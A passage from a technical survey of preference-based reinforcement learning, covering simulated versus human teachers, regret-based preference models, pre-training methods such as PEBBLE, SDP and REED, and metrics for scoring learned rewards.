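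Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and PrefPPO (the 2017 method with a newer learning algorithm) with the same pre-training. PEBBLE did better on most tasks, with large gains on the robot arm. Both methods did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal, but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc, which give wrong labels. The researchers do not single out Myopic as harmful, perhaps because walking is repetitive and the end of a clip may be a fair sample of the whole.

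On Quadruped-walk, Skip and Equal led to better results than Oracle's perfect labels. Equal probably did better because Oracle turns even the smallest difference into a firm preference, which pushes the reward model to separate segments that are practically the same. Questions that ended in ties were not wasted either. When the researchers chose the pairs the reward model was most uncertain about, Equal declared more ties than with other ways of choosing, yet the agent earned more reward.

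Wrong labels were harder to handle. Softening every label, from 1 to 0.95 and from 0 to 0.05, barely helped against the Mistake teacher on Walker-walk. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues later filtered out suspect labels during training and started from a partly trained reward model, so that early filtering errors did less damage. But Mistake's errors are independent of each other and of the behaviour on screen. A method that filters them out may still fail with a person who consistently misjudges one kind of movement.

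### The cost of asking people

Ten runs of one method on Quadruped-walk, with 1,000 comparisons each, require 10,000 answers. Contractors in 2017 needed three to five seconds per answer, so this would take 8 to 14 hours of work. At the same rate, ten runs on Sweep Into with 10,000 comparisons each would take 80 to 140 hours. Each new method needs new answers because each agent produces its own behaviour. A simulated teacher is fast, allows exact scoring, and is the same for every team. Researchers can also add one weakness to it at a time, which they cannot do with a person.

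Many researchers test their methods only with simulated teachers. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 45 preference-learning studies from 2012 to 2024 and found that 22 had used human participants other than the studies' own authors. One paper is counted both among the studies that did and among those that did not, so the true share could be exactly half. The survey covered conference, journal and workshop papers, but excluded purely theoretical work and work on language models. Where studies gave the number of participants, it ranged from 4 to 143, with a median of 19. Only 41% of the studies with human participants included non-experts, and none described its participants in enough detail to show whom the results might apply to.

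### Judging by reward earned or by regret

All six standard teachers judge a segment by the rewards earned within it, its *partial return*, although Myopic weights them unevenly. People may also consider where a segment leads. In 2022, Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge by *regret*, meaning how much worse the segment is than the best possible behaviour from the same starting point. When the dynamics involve no chance,

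$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\left[\sum_t r_t+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right]$$

where *V*\*(s) is the highest return an agent can still earn from state s. The probability of preferring a segment follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with minus the regret in place of the total reward.

Suppose a vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for a coin that it can collect once, and gains 50 on reaching a goal ten moves away. The best return from the start is 50 − 10 = 40. One segment is three moves towards the goal, for a partial return of −3. The best return from there is 50 − 7 = 43, so the regret is 40 − (−3 + 43) = 0. Another segment is three moves away from the goal, past the coin. Its partial return is −2, the best return from there is 50 − 13 = 37, and its regret is 40 − (−2 + 37) = 5. The partial-return model gives a probability of 0.73 that the detour is preferred, while the regret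 model gives a probability of 0.99 that the direct route is preferred.

Partial return and human judgment can also differ when luck affects the outcome. Buying a winning lottery ticket brings a high partial return, but a person who judges the decision may still call it a mistake.

Knox and colleagues found that regret described human preferences better than partial return and led to better learned rewards. Partial return remains the usual choice because it is simpler. Using regret requires re-estimating the best achievable return each time the learned reward changes.

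Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), tried to get people to express preferences that fit a chosen preference model. They taught participants the rules and rewards of a small grid world in which a vehicle makes deliveries, then asked them to compare paths, most of them three moves long. Some participants saw each path's partial return or regret on screen. Others practised calculating one of the two, with corrections, and then compared paths without help. A third version changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

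The table shows the share of answers that each model predicted correctly, first for a control group and then for people the researchers had steered towards that model.

| Intervention | People per group | Partial return: control, then steered | Regret: control, then steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures shown on screen | 39–43 | 48.6%, 75.3% | 55.9%, 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7%, 75.5% | 68.8%, 75.4% |
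| Training, then a different grid world | 10 | 60.0%, 86.3% | 72.9%, 72.6% |
| New question only | 9 | 54.8%, 65.2% | 69.9%, 68.7% |

In every control group, regret predicted more answers than partial return. Training towards partial return had a large effect that carried over to a new world with different rewards, but training towards regret did not carry over. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second world tired participants, and note that the control group was already close to the regret model. Participants trained on partial return rated their agreement with it at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for regret.

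These percentages describe people who understood the task well. The researchers removed participants who did poorly on a comprehension test or preferred a path with the worst possible ending, which excluded 19 of 49 from the training experiment and 33 of 60 from the question experiment.

When people's preferences matched the preference model more closely, the learned reward was not always better. Training people towards regret led to near-optimal policies more often, but training them towards partial return in the original grid world made results worse. The researchers attribute the worse results to the zero point of the reward, which equal-length segments cannot determine. To determine it, the learner needs suitable pairs in which one segment ends early, and random sampling does not reliably provide them.

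SimTeacher differs considerably from people. Partial return would predict about 90% of the Mistake teacher's answers, but it predicted only 49% to 60% of the answers from people in the control groups. Three-move paths often have similar partial returns, so the difference may be smaller for longer clips. Still, a person who judges by regret departs from partial return in a consistent direction, which none of SimTeacher's settings reproduces.

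Regret assumes that the agent will act as well as possible after the clip ends, but a person may expect it to do worse. For example, someone might reasonably reject a fast route along a cliff edge if they expected the agent to stumble, even if a perfect agent would be safe there. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which beliefs about the agent's abilities significantly changed people's preferences, and simple interventions changed those beliefs. In its simulated experiments, the learned policy often performed worse when teachers assumed a perfect agent.

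### Human and simulated labels on the same tasks

*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compared labels from a crowd with labels from an Oracle-type teacher on three DMControl tasks, in which the two-legged Walker has to stand, walk or run. Fifty people judged each pair, and the majority answer became the label. Each agent learned from 1,000 labelled pairs, collected in ten rounds, the last at step 190,000 of 500,000.

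In the first round, the people and the program judged the same pairs. The researchers trained a policy on each set of labels for 20,000 steps, and separately ran the full training. The scores are normalised returns, averaged over ten runs, with the people's results first and the program's second.

| | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical labels in the first round | 71% | 75% | 58% |
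| Return after the first round only | 0.66, 0.54 | 0.87, 0.69 | 1.01, 0.96 |
| Full training, up to step 190,000 | 0.59, 0.60 | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.40, 0.42 |
| Full training, after step 190,000 | 0.61, 0.96 | 0.80, 0.91 | 0.53, 0.60 |

People did better after the first round, when the behaviour was mostly random. They often declared a tie, while the program never did, because two sums of rewards are almost never exactly equal. Metcalf and colleagues think these weaker preferences explain the advantage, which fits Lee and colleagues' good results with Equal. Matching labels mattered less than one might expect, since the teachers agreed on only 58% of pairs on the running task, yet the returns were close.

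After the last round of answers, the policies that people had taught fell behind those taught by the program. The researchers conclude that people have more trouble guiding an agent once its behaviour is close to the goal. The agent that people were teaching to walk ran instead, with both feet off the ground at times. But the program also had an advantage in scoring, because the same reward function produced both its labels and the scores. A crowd with a somewhat different idea of how to stand well would lose points even if it taught that idea perfectly.

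Random human error cannot fully explain the gap. Agreement within the crowd rose from poor in the first round to moderate in the last, just before the crowd's policies fell behind. Keeping only the pairs on which people agreed most did not help. After one round on the walking task, those pairs gave a return of 0.56, compared with 0.87 for randomly chosen pairs.

The study supports using simulated teachers in early development, but it tested only one learning method, so it cannot show whether a method that ranks first with simulated teachers also ranks first with people. Muslimani and Taylor ran a small test of this kind. Sixteen people trained two versions of PEBBLE, the usual one and one with extra pre-training of the reward model on poor behaviour. Seven people trained them to swing up and balance a pendulum, using 40 comparisons per method, and 12 trained them to do the same with a pole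 on a cart, using 48. Three people did both tasks, and each task took a person 1 to 1.5 hours.

The version with extra pre-training did significantly better on both tasks, in either final score or speed of learning. It also did better on the cart task with the simulated teacher, with a final score of 534 against 226. With human teachers, it averaged 649 when they had no computer science background and 614 when they did. The human and simulated scores are not strictly comparable, because network size and training length differed.

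The instructions probably brought the human answers closer to the program's. The researchers told participants to prefer the clip in which the pole swung higher, even if both clips were bad, and that rapid spinning was usually worse than barely moving. They found no significant differences by gender, age, education or computer science background, but the groups were so small that the study could have missed large differences. On the pendulum task, for example, the average final score was 328 for people without a computer science background and 642 for those with one.

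People can also change their standards during training. *Pref-GUIDE* used recordings of 50 people rating agents continuously on a scale as they watched. The same person often gave very different ratings to behaviour that looked similar. The paper suggests that people reward an agent for trying at first and later expect it to succeed, although inattention could produce the same pattern. SimTeacher keeps its true reward fixed throughout a run, so it cannot test for such a shift.

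Their remedy is to compare only ratings given within the same five seconds and to treat differences below 5% of the scale as ties. They then fit a reward model for each person and label pairs of segments by a vote across the models. Policies trained on these labels outperformed those trained on raw ratings and, in the more complex tasks, those trained on a dense reward written by experts. Voting can reduce individual errors but cannot correct a misjudgement that most people share.

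### Language models as teachers

Given a description of the task, a language model can compare two segments without access to the true reward. *PRIMT*, a robot-learning system from 2025, uses large pre-trained models as judges and combines their assessments of more than one kind of input, whereas earlier systems used only one. The models also generate examples of behaviour, to make comparisons less ambiguous and help the learner identify which steps mattered. Like SimTeacher, such a teacher is cheap to query and repeatable, but its errors come from misinterpreting the task, so they may recur on every similar pair.

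In *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), the language model instead reads the task description and the simulator's code and writes six reward functions as programs. The researchers train an agent on each one, and a teacher picks the best and worst of the six resulting videos. The language model then writes six new functions, using the earlier ones and the teacher's choices. Finding the best and worst video takes nine comparisons per round, so five rounds take 45, and choosing the overall winner takes another four.

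With these 49 comparisons, the method matched or outperformed PEBBLE, PrefPPO and a PEBBLE variant on simulated control tasks that included a quadcopter and robot hands. The older methods failed on most tasks when given the same 49 comparisons, and even with 15,000 they did worse than the new method on most of the harder tasks. The language model was GPT-4, which is far weaker than current models.

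The counts exaggerate the saving, however. Each of the 49 comparisons was between fully trained agents, so one experiment required training 30 policies, while the older methods used short clips from a single training run. The language model also started with the simulator's code, and on the simplest tasks it wrote a correct reward before receiving any feedback. For every method, the reported score was the best of five experiments, which gives little indication of how often a user would get a good result.

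In those tests, a program used a hidden task score to choose the preferred videos and made no errors. Yu and colleagues also tested the method with people and found that it still worked with their noisier choices. People used it to teach a simulated humanoid to bend both legs and jump, a task for which the researchers had no reward function. The researchers caution that error-free simulated preferences leave out cases where people cannot rank the videos or have circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. No reward function can represent a circular preference, because it would have to give A a higher total than itself.

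## Pre-training before the first preference: effects of task complexity and dynamics

A teacher can compare only what the agent has already done. At the start of training the policy is usually random, so the first questions tend to be the least useful. Before the teacher gives the first answer, several methods therefore train the policy, the reward model or the *representation*, an internal description of states and actions from which the reward model computes its values. This saves many comparisons on some simulated walking tasks, but far fewer on the robot-arm tasks.

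### Why random behaviour makes poor questions

In the PEBBLE paper, Lee and colleagues pre-train the agent before asking for preferences because a random policy reaches few different states, and its movements are so incoherent that a person would struggle to say which of two clips is better.

Under random joint forces, Walker is likely to fall over and then twitch on the ground. Two clips of twitching earn almost the same total true reward, say 1.0 and 1.1. A teacher that follows the Bradley–Terry model would prefer the better clip with a probability of 0.52, barely above chance. A perfect teacher would always choose correctly, but its answer would reflect only this tiny difference in reward. In both cases the reward model learns nothing about standing or stepping, so its values for those states remain more or less arbitrary, even though they determine what the policy tries next.

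The poor agreement among the people who judged Walker's first clips also suggests that early behaviour is hard to compare.

One remedy is to begin with demonstrations, as in MoP-RL, which learns inside a model of the dynamics. But demonstrations can be hard to obtain, and Lee and colleagues wanted an agent that could prepare for the first preference query on its own.

### Letting the agent explore first

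PEBBLE starts with a period in which the agent explores without any reward from the task. It aims for a high *state entropy*,

$$\mathcal{H}(s)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(s)\right]$$

where *p*(s) is the probability density of the agent's visits at state s. Entropy is low if the agent keeps returning to a few states and high if its visits are widely spread. Computing *p*(s) is impractical in most tasks, so Lee and colleagues estimate the spread from the distances between visited states. At each step they reward the agent with

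$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t)=\log\lVert s_t-s_t^{k}\rVert$$

where $s_t^k$ is the *k*-th nearest neighbour of the current state among all the states in the agent's record. Distances of 0.1, 1 and 10 give rewards of −2.3, 0 and 2.3. In a region that the agent has visited often, the neighbours are close and the reward is low, and it falls further as the agent returns. The agent therefore has a reason to move on.

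The procedure has four steps:

1. The agent takes an action, and the program records the state, the action and the next state.
2. The program finds the *k*-th nearest neighbour, computes the reward and stores it in the record. It also divides the reward by a running estimate of its standard deviation, which keeps the scale steady.
3. The program draws random batches from the record and trains the policy to earn more of this reward.
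4. When exploration ends, the program keeps both the policy and the record, and the teacher's first questions come from the recorded behaviour.

Exploration lasted 10,000 steps in the experiments. For Walker this is ten episodes, or about four minutes of simulated movement.

The distance between two states combines the differences in all their variables. Unless the program rescales these variables first, those with a wide range, such as joint speed, affect the distance more than those with a narrow range. The agent may therefore seek out variety that has little to do with the task. In a button-pressing task, for example, it could move a robot arm in many ways without touching the button.

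With 1,400 comparisons from a perfect simulated teacher, PEBBLE matched an agent trained on the true reward on Cheetah-run, Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk. It also matched such an agent on six Meta-World tasks. These results reflect the whole method, including its reuse of old experience, so Lee and colleagues also tested the effect of adding or removing one component at a time on Quadruped-walk, using 1,400 comparisons and ten runs per version. Recalculating the rewards of old experience improved performance significantly, and adding exploration then made learning faster and raised the final score.

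The ablation covers only Quadruped, but a second test gives some evidence from other simulated robots. Lee and colleagues added the same exploration to PrefPPO, which improved results on Quadruped and Walker, but they report no such gain on Cheetah. PrefPPO learns only from fresh experience, so it cannot train its policy on data from the exploration period. Its gains must come from a better starting policy, better questions or both.

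Quadruped has twice as many joint commands as either of the other two bodies and is the hardest of the three to control. It was also the only one on which choosing questions by the reward model's uncertainty beat choosing them at random. This fits the idea that the choice of clips matters more for a more complex body, but only three bodies were tested, and they differ in more than complexity.

### When more exploration makes things worse

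*URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) tested whether longer exploration helps more, using eight methods of exploring without a task reward. The experiments used Walker, Quadruped and a robot arm called Jaco, with four tasks for each body. The researchers saved copies of each agent after 100,000, 500,000, 1 million and 2 million steps of exploration. They then trained each copy on a task's true reward for 100,000 steps and divided its score by that of an agent trained on the true reward for 2 million steps.

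The eight methods fall into three groups, which reward the agent for reaching states that a model predicts badly, for spreading its visits across states, or for learning distinct skills. Three groups, three bodies and two kinds of input (measured states or images) make 18 combinations. In nine of them, longer exploration either didn't improve later performance or made it worse. Laskin and colleagues consider this potentially the biggest drawback of the methods. They did not establish the cause, but suggest that a better way of adapting the policy learned during exploration to a task might solve part of the problem.

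When agents received measured positions and speeds, an untrained policy was competitive with most of the exploration methods after the same 100,000 steps of task training. It was not competitive when agents received images, which suggests that much of the benefit of exploration came from learning to interpret the images. The best methods reached only 40% to 70% of the reference score.

These results do not show that PEBBLE explores for too long. It explores for 10,000 steps, a tenth of the shortest period in *URLB*, and its reward for distant neighbours follows APT, one of the two best of the eight methods on measured states. PEBBLE also keeps the record of exploration when task training begins, whereas *URLB* discards it. Most importantly, the agents in *URLB* received the true reward at every step, so the benchmark tests how good a starting point the policy is, but not whether exploration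 produces clips that a teacher can compare more easily, which was Lee and colleagues' main reason for including exploration.

Exploration also poses physical risks that are easy to miss in simulation. An agent rewarded for reaching unfamiliar states has no reason to avoid falls or collisions, which are unfamiliar at first. Laskin and colleagues warn that more capable robots trained this way could inadvertently harm themselves or their surroundings, and propose research on keeping exploration within broad human preferences. That would require some preferences before exploration starts, so pre-training would no longer come before the first preference.

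### Labelling random behaviour as bad

Muslimani and Taylor note that random behaviour is usually poor, and that a reward model can learn this without a teacher. Their method, Sub-optimal Data Pre-training (SDP), collects 50,000 steps from a random policy and labels each with the task's lowest possible reward. It then trains the reward model to predict these labels by minimising the squared error.

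In a second phase, the program adds the labelled steps to the agent's record, and the agent briefly acts and learns from them. Only the new behaviour from this phase enters the pool that the program draws questions from, so the teacher does not start by judging random clips that the reward model already rates as poor.

Most of the labels are slightly wrong, because even a random policy sometimes earns more than the minimum. Muslimani and Taylor found this bias small in their tasks, and argue that the additional data can offset it by reducing the variance of the model's estimates. The approach requires every random step to be close to the worst possible. That requirement would not hold in a task that starts in a good state and changes slowly, such as keeping a car in its lane, where the first seconds of random steering may be harmless. The reward model would then start by giving low values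 to good driving, and the teacher would have to correct it.

The researchers added SDP to PEBBLE and three of its extensions, RUNE, SURF and MRN, on four DMControl and five Meta-World tasks. In each of the 36 comparisons, a simulated teacher gave the same number of answers to the versions with and without SDP, and each version was run five times. SDP significantly improved the final score or learning speed in 23 comparisons and did not significantly worsen either measure in any of the 36.

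SDP's gains in 23 of the 36 comparisons are unlikely to be due to chance. Each comparison used two measures, making 72 tests, and if SDP had no effect, about four would be significant at the 5% level, including some losses. But the comparisons cover only nine tasks and four closely related algorithms, so their results are not independent. Five runs are also too few to rule out moderate harm in the other 13 comparisons.

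Further tests on Walker-walk used a version of PEBBLE that learns from numerical ratings instead of comparisons. Using only one of SDP's two phases gave worse results than using both. The method did worst with 5,000 random steps, while 15,000 and 50,000 gave similar or better results. Since a random policy tends to revisit the same states, the 50,000-step set probably contains less than ten times as much variety as the 5,000-step set.

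SDP can also use old recordings from a related task. For three pairs of tasks with the same robot, such as Walker-stand and Walker-walk, Muslimani and Taylor took data from partly trained agents that had reached 15% to 20% of a full score on the first task. They labelled these data as bad for the second task, and PEBBLE did about as well as it did with random data from the second task. Engineers could therefore reuse failed attempts from earlier projects, as long as the same behaviour is also poor in the new task. SDP is also the extra pre-training that improved PEBBLE in the small human study described earlier.

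### Learning what an action leads to

A reward model normally assigns a value to each state and action without information about what happens next. If two different sets of joint forces leave Walker in the same posture, they should probably receive similar values, but the model can learn this only if the teacher's answers happen to cover both. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, suggest that people judge outcomes rather than individual actions, and that a reward model should therefore contain information about the dynamics.

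REED (Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics) uses one small network to turn the state into a list of numbers, another to do the same for the action, and a third to combine the two lists. From this combined representation, one layer predicts the encoded next state and another computes the reward. The prediction layer is simple so that the shared representation has to hold most of the information about the dynamics. Actions with similar consequences should then have similar representations, and a preference involving one should also inform the reward of the other.

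The prediction task needs no teacher, so it can use all of the agent's experience. Fifty comparisons of 50-step segments, by contrast, cover at most 5,000 steps, or 1% of the 500,000 the agent takes while training on Walker. REED trains the representation on all the steps so far, then selects the next comparisons for the teacher.

The first round of this training is pre-training in the sense that it takes place after PEBBLE's exploration and before the first preference. The program then repeats the training each time it updates the reward model, every 20,000 steps for Walker and every 5,000 for Meta-World. REED's results therefore show the benefit of learning the dynamics throughout training, and we cannot tell from them how much of that benefit was available before the first preference.

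Metcalf and colleagues tested two ways of training the prediction. The *distillation* variant makes the predicted and actual encodings point in the same direction. The *contrastive* variant identifies the actual next state among several candidates. Both variants need a modified reward network, so the researchers also tested that network without next-state prediction. The table gives average returns over ten runs with a perfect simulated teacher, as a fraction of the return of an agent trained on the true reward. The fractions are averages over all of training, so faster learning can raise them above 1.

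| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | Changed network only | REED, distillation | REED, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 50 | 0.21 | not tested | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Walker-walk | 500 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Quadruped-walk | 50 | 0.38 | not tested | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Quadruped-walk | 500 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Cheetah-run | 50 | 0.35 | not tested | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Cheetah-run | 500 | 0.86 | not tested | 0.88 | 0.94 |
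| Button Press | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.58 | collapsed | 0.49 |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.70 | collapsed | 0.65 |
| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.33 | collapsed | 0.21 |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.41 | collapsed | 0.47 |

The contrastive figure for Quadruped with 50 comparisons is uncertain. The paper's main table gives 0.31, but its text and appendix imply a value above 0.8. An earlier version, *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald, 2022), gives 0.83. The distillation figure of 0.65 is the same everywhere, so it is safer to use.

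Metcalf and colleagues conclude that REED needs only a tenth of the comparisons to match PEBBLE. This holds on Quadruped, where REED scored 0.65 with 50 comparisons and PEBBLE scored 0.56 with 500. With the same numbers of comparisons, REED came close to PEBBLE but stayed below it on Walker (0.66 against 0.74) and Cheetah (0.70 against 0.86). The reduction in comparisons is still considerable, and the changed network does not explain it, since on its own it did slightly worse than PEBBLE on Walker and only slightly better on Quadruped.

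The researchers also report that REED helps most when some labels are wrong, but Quadruped with 500 comparisons is an exception. There, REED gained 0.54 with perfect labels but only 0.10 to 0.16 with the Mistake teacher, which reverses one answer in ten. Learning the dynamics gives the reward model more information about which actions are alike, but no way to detect a reversed answer.

Once learned and frozen, REED's rewards generally worked better than PEBBLE's for training new agents from scratch under unchanged dynamics. For Quadruped with more than 200 comparisons, the new agents even outperformed those that had trained while the reward was being learned. For Walker they usually did slightly worse, which suggests that the reward model had overfitted to the first agent's behaviour.

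### Why the robot arm gained less

On Button Press with 2,500 comparisons, the mean score was 0.37 without REED and 0.49 with it. The standard deviations over ten runs were 0.18 and 0.25, so the difference could easily be chance. Without the prediction task, the changed network reached 0.58 on Button Press, and 0.33 against REED's 0.21 on Sweep Into with the same number of comparisons. In Meta-World with few comparisons, then, the changed network accounts for the whole gain, and learning the dynamics adds nothing measurable. Metcalf and colleagues write that this network doesn't meaningfully affect performance, which is true of the walking tasks but not of these.

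They attribute the weak results to Meta-World's slower dynamics and to the similarity of its observations to one another. They measured similarity as the cosine of the angle between two states treated as vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. Across all pairs of measured states in the agent's record, the average was 0.9. If the next state looks almost the same as every other state, the network learns little about the action from predicting it.

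Similar states also explain why the distillation variant collapsed. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\cos(\hat{y},y)$$

where ŷ is the predicted encoding of the next state and *y* the actual one. The lowest possible value is −1. A network can reach it by giving every state the same encoding and ignoring the action, because the prediction is then always right. Such a representation is useless for a reward model, which could no longer distinguish a pressed button from an untouched one. In the contrastive variant this shortcut fails. With 100 candidates and identical encodings, the network would pick the true next state only once in 100 attempts, and its loss would be high.

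But the contrastive task also has a shortcut. Metcalf and colleagues noted in 2022 that in Meta-World the goal's position is part of the state and differs between episodes. The network can therefore often recognise the right next state by its goal, without predicting how the arm moves. They expected larger gains with images, and the 2024 results partly support this. On Button Press with 10,000 comparisons, REED raised the score from 0.27 to between 0.34 and 0.46, and the distillation variant did not collapse. On Sweep Into, every version scored 0.12 or lower.

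"Slower dynamics" here means that little changes from one step to the next. This may be partly because a step in Meta-World is half as long as one in Walker. For the image versions of Meta-World, Metcalf and colleagues found it important to predict the state five steps ahead instead of one, which gives the arm more time to move. They also had to train the representation less often on Sweep Into, because the network otherwise overfit to near-identical steps and predicted preferences less accurately.

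### Representations learned entirely without rewards

The clearest example of strict representation pre-training comes from offline learning, where the agent has only a fixed set of recordings. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) learn a representation from the recordings alone before using any preferences.

The first stage learns where each action leads in the long run. For a given policy, let *M*(s, a, s′, a′) be the expected number of future visits to state s′ with action a′ after the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The expected return of the action is then

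$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s',a'}M(s,a,s',a')\,r(s',a')$$

If an action leads to five discounted visits to a target worth 1 each and two to an obstacle worth −1 each, its expected return is 5 − 2 = 3. *M* depends on the dynamics and the policy but contains no reward, so a program can learn it before anyone has chosen a task. Storing *M* for every pair would be impossible in a large task, so Yang and colleagues use an existing method that approximates it by the product of the outputs of two networks, *F* for the starting point and *B* for the destination.

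A list of numbers *z*, usually a few hundred long, specifies the task. Pre-training covers many random values of *z* and learns a policy for each. The program then only has to find the right *z* for a task, because a policy for that *z* is already available.

Preferences can supply *z* if the reward is a weighted sum of the outputs of *B*. Let *b*₁ and *b*₂ be the averages of those outputs over the two segments. When the outputs are also uncorrelated and equally scaled, which pre-training encourages, the Bradley–Terry model becomes

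$$P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{e^{z\cdot b_1}}{e^{z\cdot b_1}+e^{z\cdot b_2}}$$

With *B* fixed, this makes the search for *z* a convex problem, so it can't get stuck in a poor local solution. Yang and colleagues describe the method as needing no reward model because it never trains a separate reward network. Under these assumptions, however, *z* itself defines a simple reward function. Having only a few hundred weights to fit is probably one reason the method needs few comparisons.

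The general representation may not suit a particular task well, so a second version of the method keeps adjusting *F* and *B* while it searches for *z*. The researchers tested both versions with 2,000 comparisons on 16 DMControl tasks. They used recordings of agents that had explored for novelty, to avoid the D4RL datasets on which wrong rewards can produce good behaviour. Scores are out of 1,000, and the table averages them over four tasks per body and five runs per task.

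| Body | Best of five existing preference methods | Pre-trained representation, search for *z* only | Representation adjusted as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 313 | 424 | 622 |
| Walker | 254 | 533 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 631 | 663 | 847 |
| PointMass | 338 | 69 | 571 |

(The 424 for Cheetah is the average of the four task scores; the paper's printed average of 345 does not match them.)

Strict pre-training followed by a search for *z* improved on the existing methods for the three walking or running bodies, although only slightly on Quadruped. It failed on PointMass, where the agent moves a point to one of four corners. Adjusting the representation with preferences helped in every environment, so a large part of the final advantage came after the first preference.

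Yang and colleagues also combined the pre-trained representation with an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model. This version scored 537 on Cheetah, 601 on Walker and 714 on Quadruped, again above the best existing methods but below their own method. The representation therefore seems to explain much of the gain, and their way of using preferences seems to explain a further part.

On the Quadruped tasks, reducing the number of comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered the score by only about 10%. Reversing up to 20% of the answers lowered the score gradually, and the method still outperformed the others.

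The advantage was again less consistent in manipulation tasks. With human labels on a Meta-World button task, the method succeeded in 71% of attempts, against 70% for an existing method. In two tasks with a simulated hand and a pen, it scored 70 against 76 on one dataset and 89 against 75 on the other. The researchers attribute the weaker result on the first dataset to the small amount of pre-training data.

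### Separating the possible causes

Walking tasks have shown larger gains from learned representations than robot-arm tasks, but the two suites differ in many ways at once. REED's smallest tests used 50 comparisons for Walker and 2,500 for Button Press, and clips are much shorter in Meta-World, the robot-arm suite. Four properties of the tasks could explain the difference in gains, and researchers have tested some much more thoroughly than others.

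| Property | Changed while the task stayed the same? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Size and form of the state | Form only, in REED and *URLB* | measured states against images |
| Speed of the dynamics | No | Meta-World against DMControl |
| Diversity of the data | Partly | exploration on and off in PEBBLE |
| Difficulty of exploration | Only in very small tasks | *DERAIL*'s *Branching* |

State size alone cannot explain the difference. Meta-World's states are larger than Walker's and smaller than Quadruped's, yet REED gained less there than on either. The tests with images keep the body, dynamics and goal fixed but make the state both larger and harder to interpret, and they lowered scores considerably. On Walker with 500 comparisons, PEBBLE's score fell from 0.74 to 0.11, while REED's fell only from about 0.9 to just under 0.6, so REED's advantage was much larger with images. With 50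 comparisons, its advantage was smaller with images, at most 0.22 compared with more than 0.4 with measured states. Learning the dynamics cannot make up for having too few answers from the teacher.

The role of speed is inferred from comparisons between suites. Predicting five steps ahead helped with image observations in Meta-World, which fits that explanation, but it changed the learning method without changing the arm's motion.

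PEBBLE's ablation on Quadruped comes closest to a controlled test of diversity. Exploration gave the teacher more varied clips, but it also gave the agent a different starting policy and more useful experience. A cleaner test would show the teacher the varied clips and then start the agent with an untrained policy and an empty replay buffer. Muslimani and Taylor varied the number of random steps, which is related to diversity but not the same. REED measured the similarity of states in Meta-World but did not vary it.

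The four PointMass tasks share a body, dynamics and recordings and differ only in the target corner, so comparing them shows how the target's location affects performance. Yang and colleagues' full method scored 927 at the top left and 6 at the bottom right. Methods that received the true reward scored at most 236 at the bottom right, so the preferences cannot be the only problem. The researchers mainly blame the recordings, which contain little data from some regions, and add that short clips gave little information about those regions. But a rarely visited corner may also be hard to reach, in which case poor coverage is itself a result of difficult exploration.

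*Branching* better isolates the difficulty of exploration, because changing only how the agent explored improved the preference method there. The larger tasks discussed here have no comparable test. *URLB* ranks Walker as the easiest body to explore and the Jaco arm as the hardest, but they also differ in their states and dynamics.

Speed would be fairly easy to test on Button Press by making the arm hold each action for two or four steps, with the same arm, goal and state. The agent would then make fewer decisions per second, so a fair comparison would require the same change for the agent trained on the true reward.

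## Scoring a learned reward

Li and colleagues recommend training an algorithm on deliberately wrong rewards, which shows how much it gains from the right one. Researchers mostly judge a particular learned reward by its accuracy on held-out preferences and by the return of a policy trained on it. A robot trained on a reward with high accuracy can still learn to move a spoon behind the head of the person it should feed. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, introduced in 2025, compares the ranking of whole trajectories under the learned reward with a person's ranking or the ranking under the true reward.

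### Accuracy on held-out preferences

The program fits the reward to some of the compared pairs and keeps the rest for testing. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the learned reward gives the preferred segment the higher total. Random guessing is right 50% of the time on average. Measuring accuracy requires neither a trained policy nor the true reward, so it also works when people make the comparisons.

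However, accuracy measures a learned reward only on the kinds of behaviour in the test pairs. It also gives every mistake the same weight, whether the two segments were nearly equal or one ended in a crash.

Accuracy also ignores the size of the gaps between rewards. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved for language models, in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still train a policy extremely slowly if it gives almost the same reward to all the outputs the policy is likely to produce. Their lower bound on training time scales as the variance of those rewards to the power −1/3, so a variance a thousand times smaller raises the bound tenfold. A walking robot might have a similar problem if its reward clearly separated walking from falling but barely separated one stumble from another.

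### Normalised return

Researchers usually score the whole procedure by normalised return, which is the true return of the policy trained on the learned reward divided by that of a policy trained on the true reward. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) converted human ratings into comparisons, then fitted rewards for Hopper to those comparisons. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the resulting policies earned 991 on average, against 2,540 for training on the true reward, a normalised return of 0.39.

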